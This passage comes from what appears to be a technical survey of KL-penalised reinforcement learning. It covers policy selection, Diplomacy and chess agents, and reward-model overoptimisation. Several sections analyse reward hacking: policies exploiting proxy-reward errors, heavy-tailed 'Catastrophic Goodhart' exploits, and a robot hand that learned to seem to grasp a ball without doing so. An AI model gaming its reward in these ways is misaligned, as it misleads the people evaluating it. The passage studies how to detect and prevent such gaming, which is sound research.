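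Policies like E matter only if the user cannot randomise. Sending half of the requests to A and half to C gives an average return of 15.5 at no more than 4 nats, which dominates E. Randomising may be acceptable for a chatbot, but Röpke and colleagues argue that deterministic policies are often needed for safety, accountability and interpretability, citing medical treatment protocols as an example. A plant operator may also prefer one controller with known behaviour to a random choice between two. In those cases, a sweep should include deviation budgets as well as penalty weights.

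A user may also not know the exact constraint limit before training. Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022), in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, treat the reward and the costs as separate objectives and learn which weighting of them satisfies the constraints. One version of their method learns a set of constraint-satisfying policies, so the user does not have to specify an exact limit.

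### Human-like play as a measured case

Recorded board games show how people played, so they allow a direct check of what a policy loses by moving away from human behaviour. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations from the current position. A constant, c_puct, controls how strongly the search follows a network's suggested moves. When c_puct is very large, the search plays like the network alone, and when it is near zero, the search picks the move with the highest estimated value. Earlier theory shows that this search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty that grows with c_puct.

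The table gives the percentage of moves that each model predicted correctly in held-out games. The three Maia networks imitate chess players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. The standard errors are about 0.1 or less.

| Network | Alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
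| Maia1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Too weak a penalty worsens every network's predictions, and the best value depends on the strength of the chess players the network imitates. A value of 2 is best for the strongest players but already worsens predictions for the weakest, perhaps because stronger players calculate further ahead.

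To measure strength, the researchers ran 1,000 games between the search and the network alone at each setting. At some settings, the search won more than 90% of these games and also predicted human moves better than the network did. These settings dominate the network if the two objectives are strength and agreement with human moves. If the second objective is instead deviation from the network, no setting can dominate the network, because its deviation is zero. A sweep that measured only KL divergence from the network would have made these improvements look like a drawback.

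Diplomacy is harder because seven players choose their moves at the same time, so the value of a move depends on what the others do. Jacob and colleagues developed piKL for this setting. On each turn, a network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and another network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The algorithm then repeatedly samples an action for each player and updates the players' policies in response. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write each player's policy as

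π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ log π_ref(a))/(κ + λ)]

Here Q(a) is the average payoff that action a would have had against the other players' sampled actions, and λ is the penalty weight. The number κ shrinks as sampling continues. When it reaches zero, the formula becomes π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the exponential tilting from the section on the best attainable return.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy's KL divergence from the reference is eventually at most the largest possible payoff divided by λ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 10 nats for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for λ = 0.001. These bounds are too loose to be much help in choosing λ, so one has to measure the results.

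The piKL experiments measured prediction of human moves on 226 held-out games and strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. On these measurements, search without a penalty is dominated, and the useful choices start at a small positive penalty. When eight different agents played in mixed groups, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without a penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

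A penalty can raise a Diplomacy player's score by helping it predict the other players, but its own actions need not be equally restrained. Bakhtin and colleagues separate prediction from action in DiL-piKL, which samples a different λ for each player in every round of the calculation. The values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, so the calculation covers both players who follow human habits closely and players who mostly pursue their own advantage. The agent then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, it uses larger values throughout and plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

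Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL in self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. In games among a mixed set of programs, these scored 29% and 28%, while an agent trained to respond to exact copies of the imitation policy scored 18%. Assuming that other players follow that reference policy perfectly seems to have hurt the third agent, although the agents also differed in other parts of their training.

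The human tournament is less conclusive. Each agent played 50 games, with six human opponents per game, and 62 people took part overall. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, the agent trained against imitators scored 23%, and an agent trained by self-play without human data scored 13%. The standard errors were 3 or 4 points. Bakhtin and colleagues say these results do not show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or clearly distinguish it from the agent trained against imitators. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Still, three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

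### Rules for choosing one policy

After removing the dominated policies, the user still has to choose among the rest. Suppose a sweep leaves these six.

| Deviation (nats) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

A *deviation ceiling* selects the policy with the highest return among those whose deviation is within a set limit. With a ceiling of 5 nats, it selects the policy at 4 nats. The rule suits a user who is mainly concerned about unfamiliar behaviour or about a learned reward that becomes unreliable far from the reference. If a policy's deviation is measured at 4.8 nats with a standard error of 0.2, its true deviation may well exceed the ceiling of 5.

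A *minimum return* rule selects the policy that reaches a target return with the smallest deviation. With a target of 18, that is the policy at 8 nats. The rule makes sense when a new controller is worth installing only if it saves a certain amount. But if the return is a flawed proxy, the rule allows any amount of deviation needed to reach the target.

An *exchange rate* is the amount of return the user would give up to avoid one nat of deviation. The user multiplies each policy's deviation by this rate, subtracts the result from the policy's return, and picks the policy with the highest remainder. Any rate between 0.5 and 1 selects the policy at 4 nats, and a rate of 0.4 selects the one at 8 nats. The rate plays the same role as β, so this rule can never select a policy like E. Few people know how much return they would give up to avoid a nat, but they may find it easier to decide this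 for a consequence they can observe, such as a one-point drop in the share of human moves predicted correctly.

The *point of diminishing gains*, or knee, is where further deviation starts to add much less return. A common way to find it is to scale both axes from 0 to 1 and take the policy furthest above the straight line between the two ends of the front. In the table, this is the policy at 4 nats. Adding a policy with a return of 20.5 at 40 nats would move the knee to 8 nats, even though the other six policies stay the same and nobody may want the new one.

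The theoretical curve shows how much the knee depends on scaling. If the gain in return grows with the square root of the deviation, the knee lies at a quarter of the largest deviation in the sweep, whatever that is. If the horizontal axis shows the square root of the deviation instead, the curve is a straight line with no knee. The knee can help pick policies for closer study, but it does not show how much deviation is acceptable.

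In Diplomacy, a user who needs the agent to follow human conventions could set a minimum for the share of human moves it predicts correctly. If that minimum is the imitation policy's accuracy, piKL with λ = 0.1 at least approximately meets it and scores higher than the imitation policy. A user who cares mainly about winning would prefer λ = 0.001.

### Screening policies offline before live tests

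The return in an offline sweep is an estimate, and a live test may give a different result. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest combines offline sweeps with live tests for its main feed. The objectives are how often people save posts and how often they see posts related to one they have opened. Neither is deviation from a reference policy, but the procedure would be much the same if one were.

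Zhou and colleagues' system chooses how heavily Pinterest's ranking weights each objective for each request. To collect data, Pinterest used weights drawn at random from 49 combinations on up to 1.25% of requests. The researchers trained on 14 days of this data, then evaluated 25 settings on the following week's records, using only the requests where a setting chose the same weights as the random draw. They removed dominated policies and chose three of the rest for live testing, one near each end of the front and one at the knee. Each ran for two weeks on 1% of traffic.

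| Policy | Saves, offline estimate | Saves, live | Related posts, offline estimate | Related posts, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| Knee | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related posts | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The offline estimates ranked the three policies correctly on both objectives but were less reliable for the size of the changes. The estimated gain in related posts for the last policy was about four times the live gain, and the knee policy had a small estimated gain but a slight live loss. In a second test with separate settings for three groups of users, the estimate for the balanced policy in one group was a 3.1% rise in saves, but saves fell by 1.4%.

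Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between the offline and live results in the first test and conclude that the offline front is a useful guide for choosing policies. Each correlation was calculated from three points, and with so few points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.986 about one time in ten. The results support using offline estimates to narrow down the candidates, but choosing a policy by a minimum return or an exchange rate also requires knowing the size of the gains, which only the live tests measured well.

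## When the measured return is misleading

Pinterest's offline estimates ranked three policies correctly but were wrong about the size of their gains. A flawed measure of return can also rank policies in the wrong order. Training makes this more likely because it searches for policies with high scores, and some policies score highly only because of errors in the reward. The *proxy front* is the set of policies that are undominated when return is measured by the proxy reward, and the *true front* is the set that are undominated when return is measured by the true reward. A policy can therefore be on the proxy front but not on the true front.

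In the example with three answers, the reference policy gives the answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the proxy rewards are correct for the first two answers, but the third has a true reward of 0. The policies below all lie on the proxy front.

| Penalty weight β | Deviation (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
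| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | 2 | 0 |

The policy at β = 0.5 has a lower true reward than the policy at β = 1 and deviates more, so it is dominated. The true reward peaks at 0.40, where the deviation is 0.47 nats. Even that policy is far from the true front, since a policy optimised for the true reward could reach 0.94 at 1.11 nats.

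### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring the true reward of many policies requires many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

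The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's gold reward to zero. The fitted formulas are

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two formulas. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to predict from early measurements. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.4, that peak is at about 20 nats, but lowering b to 0.36 moves it to about 35. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats.

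Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward declined more slowly. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score raises the true reward by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy. With a variance of 1 for the true reward and 0.25 for the noise, that share is 80%, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar replies. For example, longer answers may be better throughout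 the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. In their experiment, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, so increasing the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

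The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and errors that it shares with the proxies do not appear in the measurements. Some independent support comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the training objective for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation.

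### How much deviation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the deviation budget in nats. Beyond some deviation, the data cannot identify better answers, and a larger budget does not help.

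The model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Each comparison shows, perhaps with noise, which of two responses has the higher reward. Whoever collects the comparisons does not know which prompt will come up. The first limit on the gain is the bound σ√(2K) proved earlier.

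The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an expected reward of μ. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the roughly 2pM compared responses. For n independent normal rewards, the highest exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. A careful version of this argument, which allows for the random number of relevant responses, gives

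gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a data set can get near this limit if it consists of comparisons between every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveal their full ranking. Because log √M is half of log M, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of up to about √2 when the numbers are large.

They therefore advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Multiplying the number of comparisons, M, by 100 adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever p is. If p = 0.01, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log(pM) from 3.4 to 8.0 nats and the approximate ceiling on the gain from 2.6σ to 4.0σ. If p = 0.001, log(pM) is only 5.7 nats at 300,000 comparisons. Since p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure from a data set, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget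 that already works than for setting the first one.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these to make as many as 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers looked for the highest gold reward over a range of deviations, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They either picked the best of N responses or reweighted them by exponential tilting.

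With the smallest proxy, exact labels and best-of-N, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so the returns to more data clearly diminish. The square root is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted slightly better for this proxy (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were exact. Each fit used ten reward models, and √log M is almost linear in log M over the range tested, so these fits provide little evidence for choosing between the two.

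These fits concern the height of the peak, not the deviation at which it occurs, so they do not directly test the advice on setting K. They also involve no policy training or human ratings, and best-of-8,192 corresponds to a deviation of only about 8 nats. The gold rewards for the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed, which suggests the pattern does not depend on exact normality. A bigger departure is that real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, whereas in the theory a comparison is informative only about the responses it includes.

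The theory is also better at explaining why the true reward reaches a ceiling than why it then falls. In the construction that comes near the limit, the proxy is the average true reward given the data. A policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy further cannot lower the expected true reward. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from proxies with errors that their training data do not correct.

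The source of the comparisons may therefore matter as much as their number. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times on fresh comparisons raises the gold reward at distance d by b · d · log k, if a and b stay constant and the distances d add up. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for large k.

### Rare errors that KL barely registers

The bound σ√(2K) also limits how much error a policy can exploit, provided that very large errors are rare enough. This condition fails for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

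Suppose the probability that the proxy's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, and that errors are unrelated to true quality. The trained policy raises the share of outputs with errors above t to 10/t and scales down the probabilities of the rest.

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, trained policy | Gain in proxy reward | Deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | about 15 | 1.06 |
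| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | about 15 | 0.0024 |

The gain stays the same because the errors grow as fast as their share shrinks. The deviation falls towards zero because KL divergence depends on the increase in probability only through its logarithm. With normally distributed errors, a deviation of 0.0024 nats could shift the average error by at most 0.07 standard deviations. The true reward does not change in any row, so training appears successful although the policy is no better than the reference. In the last row, a chi-squared penalty would be about 10 million, for the reason given in the earlier rare-output example.

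The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. To see whether real reward models have this problem, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The scores of ordinary model-written text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have increased the deviation from the reference policy by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

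Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall, probably because the errors depend on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy has errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But a proxy score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary answer with a huge error, because a true reward of 10 is far rarer. Strong selection for high proxy scores therefore stops improving the answers, even though the errors are light-tailed.

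Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes its heavy tail. This is reasonable for a learned score whose extreme values mean little, but it can distort a reward when those values reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

### Capping each reward where it stops being useful

Many rewards combine several scores, which may become unreliable at different values. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) limit each score separately in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They define a score's *proxy point* as the value beyond which raising the score lowers the true evaluation. In the example at the start of this section, the proxy point is a proxy reward of 1.00.

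Their case study trains GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward measures how much the wording of the new reply overlaps with the recorded one, and the other measures whether the two replies have the same intent. In place of human judgement, the researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on one component at a time without a KL penalty, this average first rose and then fell. The best combination of the two component scores differed from the two proxy points, the scores at which the average peaked in the separate runs, because the components are correlated.

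In one version of the method, the deviation becomes the objective and the rewards become constraints:

minimise D(π, π_ref) subject to J_i(π) = θ_i for every component i

Here J_i is the expected value of component i and θ_i is its proxy point. Training gives each component a weight and adjusts it by dual ascent, so the weight grows while the component's value is below its proxy point and shrinks while the value is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the value back down. Another version only requires each component to reach its proxy point. Its weights cannot go below zero, so a component can drift past its proxy point while training improves a correlated one.

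When there is a single reward and the policy can be any distribution, the solution to the constrained problem is an exponentially tilted policy on the ordinary proxy front, and the target only sets β. The method can therefore find better policies than a sweep over β only when the reward has several components, because it changes their relative weights as each approaches its limit.

Finding the proxy points requires some access to the true evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues either fit a surface to results from several runs or search for the points during a single run, querying the evaluation periodically. They report better evaluation performance than with existing methods. The targets may not carry over to other training methods, since two policies can reach the same score in different ways and only one of them may exploit an error. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported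 Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a learned reward model and found that the function that keeps the weights between −1 and 1 made them react too slowly. A weight could stay high long after its component had reached the target, so the paper replaced the function with clipping.

### Restricting the policy or changing the objective

Tightening the limit on deviation does not change the objective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that it also suppresses useful improvements and distracts from the question of what to optimise. The paper proposes DRRO instead, which measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for every reward function within a total distance δ of the proxy reward. It then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

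In the three-answer example with δ = 2, DRRO gives the answers probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. If the proxy is correct, this policy earns 1.75, and the policy with a KL penalty of β = 1 earns 0.81. If the third answer is really worth 0, the DRRO policy earns 0.25 and the KL policy earns 0.39. DRRO guards against errors in the reward without using the reference probabilities, so it can put most of the probability on an answer that the reference almost never gives. As δ grows, the ideal solution approaches equal probabilities for all responses. For a language model this would mean random text, but in practice training starts from the initial model and uses only replies sampled during training.

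The reply to this argument is that limiting deviation contains the damage even when nobody knows where the reward is wrong. The same paper proves such a bound by applying the entropy inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound to the absolute difference between the proxy and the true reward. The resulting bound on the trained policy's average error rises with its KL divergence from the reference. DRRO also relies on this bound, since its final version increases δ as the KL divergence grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the bound is infinite. If rewards and errors are sub-Gaussian, the σ√(2K) bound limits both the gain and the shift in average error, so both limits grow with the square root of the deviation budget. Cutting the budget from 2 nats to 0.5 therefore halves both limits, which reduces the possible harm but does not improve the ratio of benefit to harm.

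The experiments trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Two of the remedies compared combine several reward models, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. Another, standard robust optimisation, maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case shortfall. The table shows each method at its highest gold reward, measured as the gain over the initial policy.

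| Method | Gold gain | Proxy gain | Deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Average minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Robust, worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

DRRO reached the highest gold reward, so changing the objective can help. But every method got worse once its policy had moved too far from the reference policy. The researchers used KL divergence only to plot results and set DRRO's δ, not as a penalty in training, so the experiment does not show that DRRO beats a well-tuned KL penalty or that combining the two would bring no benefit. They also tuned the settings with a stronger reward model, so a user without a trustworthy second evaluator may not get the same gains.

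### Errors outside the recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem even when the reward is correct. Here the proxy is the estimated return, and the true reward is the return in the real system. The estimate can be wrong because the learned action values are wrong or because a learned model mispredicts what the actions do.

The average error on recorded data can be small even when the errors on rare actions are large. Suppose a controller chose an action 1% of the time, and the average error in estimated value over the logged actions is 0.02. If all the error falls on that action, its estimated value is off by 2. A new policy that chooses it half the time then has an average error of 1. This is 50 times the average in the data, and 50 is the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing the action to the controller's. The DRRO paper derives a guarantee of this form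 for reward errors, using reasoning from offline reinforcement learning. For an action that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and more data from the same controller will not help.

Errors in a model of the system can also accumulate. If a learned plant model predicts 0.1 degrees too little heating per step at a valve setting missing from its training logs, its forecast is 5 degrees too low after 50 steps. A policy trained inside the model may choose that setting because the forecast makes it look safe. Testing the model on held-out logs would not reveal the mistake if those logs also lack the setting. Differences between the forecasts of separately trained models can indicate such gaps in the data, although models built on the same assumptions may make the same wrong forecast.

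A 2019 comparison of offline methods found that estimated values alone are a poor basis for choosing a policy. A short live test of the next candidate policy, with only a small deviation from the reference, provides real outcomes and adds data where the old logs had none.

### Checking for overoptimisation

The first check is to score the policy with another reward model that plays no part in its training. This held-out model should be trained on different comparisons and preferably start from a different base model, because models that share data or a base model tend to share errors. Whether its score rises or falls matters more than the gap between its score and the proxy's, because scores from different models need not have the same scale. In the table above, the proxy gain was well above the gold gain for every method, even at the best point. The warning sign is a held-out score that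 stops rising while the proxy score continues to rise.

If developers repeatedly use the held-out model to choose settings or stopping points, they begin to select for its errors too, and they need another evaluator for the final comparison. A language model can serve as the judge, but it may share the proxy's bias toward long or confident answers. Comparing replies of similar length shows whether a gain depends on length. It also helps to check how much of the proxy gain comes from the highest-scoring 1% of replies. In the heavy-tailed example, the whole gain could come from one reply in 10,000, which a random sample of 1,000 would miss about 90% of the time.

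Human ratings are the most direct check, and they should cover policies at several deviations from the reference, because testing only one cannot show whether quality has passed its peak. Gao and colleagues' formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, so sensible points would be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, which are evenly spaced in the square root. Raters should compare each policy's replies with the reference's without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons per policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two policies' win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,600 comparisons per policy.

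The simplest stopping rule, described by Moskovitz and colleagues, is to collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when they decline. This is expensive, and the decline appears only after the policy has passed the peak, so developers need to keep earlier checkpoints to return to. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggests stopping early when in doubt. Whatever the constants a and b, a policy has 85% of the maximum gain at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, but only 61% at four times the peak's. A limit found for one method may not suit another, since PPO peaked at 27 nats and GRPO at 39 with the same proxy.

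Ratings can also fail to reflect what people need. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. When evaluators can check the outcome, for instance by running a program or testing whether the robot can lift the ball, they should use that check alongside the ratings.

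## Whether language model training still needs the penalty

Developers now train many language models on *checkable rewards*, which a program computes by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on generated code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one. Confident wording or extra length does not by itself raise the reward, so checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones. Developers may also want the model's behaviour to change a lot, because a model that solves few problems at the start may need to reason quite differently.

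Both points weaken the case for a penalty on deviation, but a check can still be flawed, as in the exact-match run that Verma describes. It also covers only the training tasks and usually tests only the final answer.

### Training with little or no penalty

Two reasoning systems from 2025, DAPO (Yu and colleagues) and Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu and colleagues), removed the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that advocates of removal consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. DAPO's overall results cannot show how much removing the penalty helped because, as *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out, DAPO also changed the clipping rule and discarded questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. ProRL, also from 2025, kept the penalty and periodically reset the reference policy.

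Researchers who keep the penalty often make it very weak. Lin and colleagues' baseline uses a weight of 0.02 on the average KL per token. A deviation of 100 nats over a 1,000-token reply incurs a penalty of only 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses a per-token weight of 0.0001 for mathematics.

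Even a weak penalty can matter on questions the model has already mastered. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group average. If all the replies are correct, every reward equals the average, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Only the penalty then affects the update for that question, and it pulls the model back towards the reference.

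### Two equally correct answers

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly with method A 30% of the time, correctly with method B 10% of the time, and incorrectly the other 60%. The policies below are always correct.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Average reward | Deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 |
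| Reference's ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 |

The reward alone cannot rank these policies. The last one, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, is the reference restricted to correct answers. Dymetman proves that no other fully correct policy has a smaller KL divergence from the reference, so any positive penalty weight favours it.

Exponential tilting keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so A stays three times as likely as B at any β, and only the share of wrong answers changes. If p is the reference's accuracy and μ the accuracy of the best policy,

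μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.4, a penalty weight of β = 0.2 on the whole answer gives an accuracy of 99%. As β approaches zero, the accuracy approaches 100% and the deviation approaches −ln p. Perfect accuracy requires a deviation of only 0.92 nats on a question that the reference answers correctly 40% of the time, and 4.6 nats on one that it answers correctly 1% of the time. If the policy could be any distribution, a small penalty would allow nearly perfect accuracy.

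Without a penalty, the split between A and B depends on how training proceeds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under suitable conditions, training on reward alone still reaches the fully correct policy nearest to the starting point. They treat training as repeatedly sampling answers from the model, keeping the correct ones, and refitting the model to them. In the example, this would preserve the 3 to 1 ratio.

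Ordinary small gradient steps don't necessarily preserve the original ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, A and B. In a simple model, each answer has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to the answer's current probability, so A, which starts out more likely, gains faster than B. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, A is about 24 times as likely as B, even with no sampling noise. If a trainer then resets the reference to the current policy, the penalty will favor keeping this 24-to-1 ratio instead of the original one.

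A penalty preserves the ratio of A to B only while their rewards are exactly equal. If A's reward is 0.05 higher because it is shorter, and β is 0.01, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e⁵, or about 148.

### Loss of variety in trained models

A model that has lost variety may do better on a single attempt but worse when a user samples many answers and needs only one to be correct. Dymetman cites growing evidence that this happens after training on checkable rewards, and that the trained model is sometimes less likely than the original to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts.

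One explanation is that a network can usually only approximate the filtered model. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference's ratios among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Their deviations from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The second policy gains 0.05 in reward for 0.78 nats of extra deviation, so it scores higher on the penalised objective whenever β is below about 0.064. If these were the only policies available, lowering β to gain accuracy would favour the narrower one.

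Sampling makes lost variety hard to recover. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a paper on image generators, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the KL penalty acts only on outputs that the current model produces. If the probability of method B has fallen to 0.0001, a group of eight replies has less than a 0.1% chance of including B, so training almost never raises B's probability directly.

Their method adds a reward for differences between images made from the same prompt, and changes the sampling and the prompts. It produced 4% to 81% more diversity than the comparison methods at equal scores for matching the task. These results concern images and learned rewards, but they suggest that someone who needs variety may do better to reward it than to rely on a penalty.

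Training on checkable rewards does not always reduce success over many attempts. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose from 61.6% to 70.0% after training with GRPO and a penalty. Training could still reduce success over hundreds of attempts, or on problems the original model rarely solves.

### Changing the penalty with accuracy

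Lin and colleagues argue that a constant penalty is too strong when the model is failing and too weak when it is succeeding. Their method, EXPO, sets the weight according to the average accuracy x of the current batch:

β_eff = β · (1 + tanh x)/2

With β = 0.02, the weight is 0.010 if every reply is wrong, 0.015 at 50% accuracy and 0.018 if every reply is correct. EXPO also favours training questions that the model currently solves about half the time.

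The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each change alone and with both together. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
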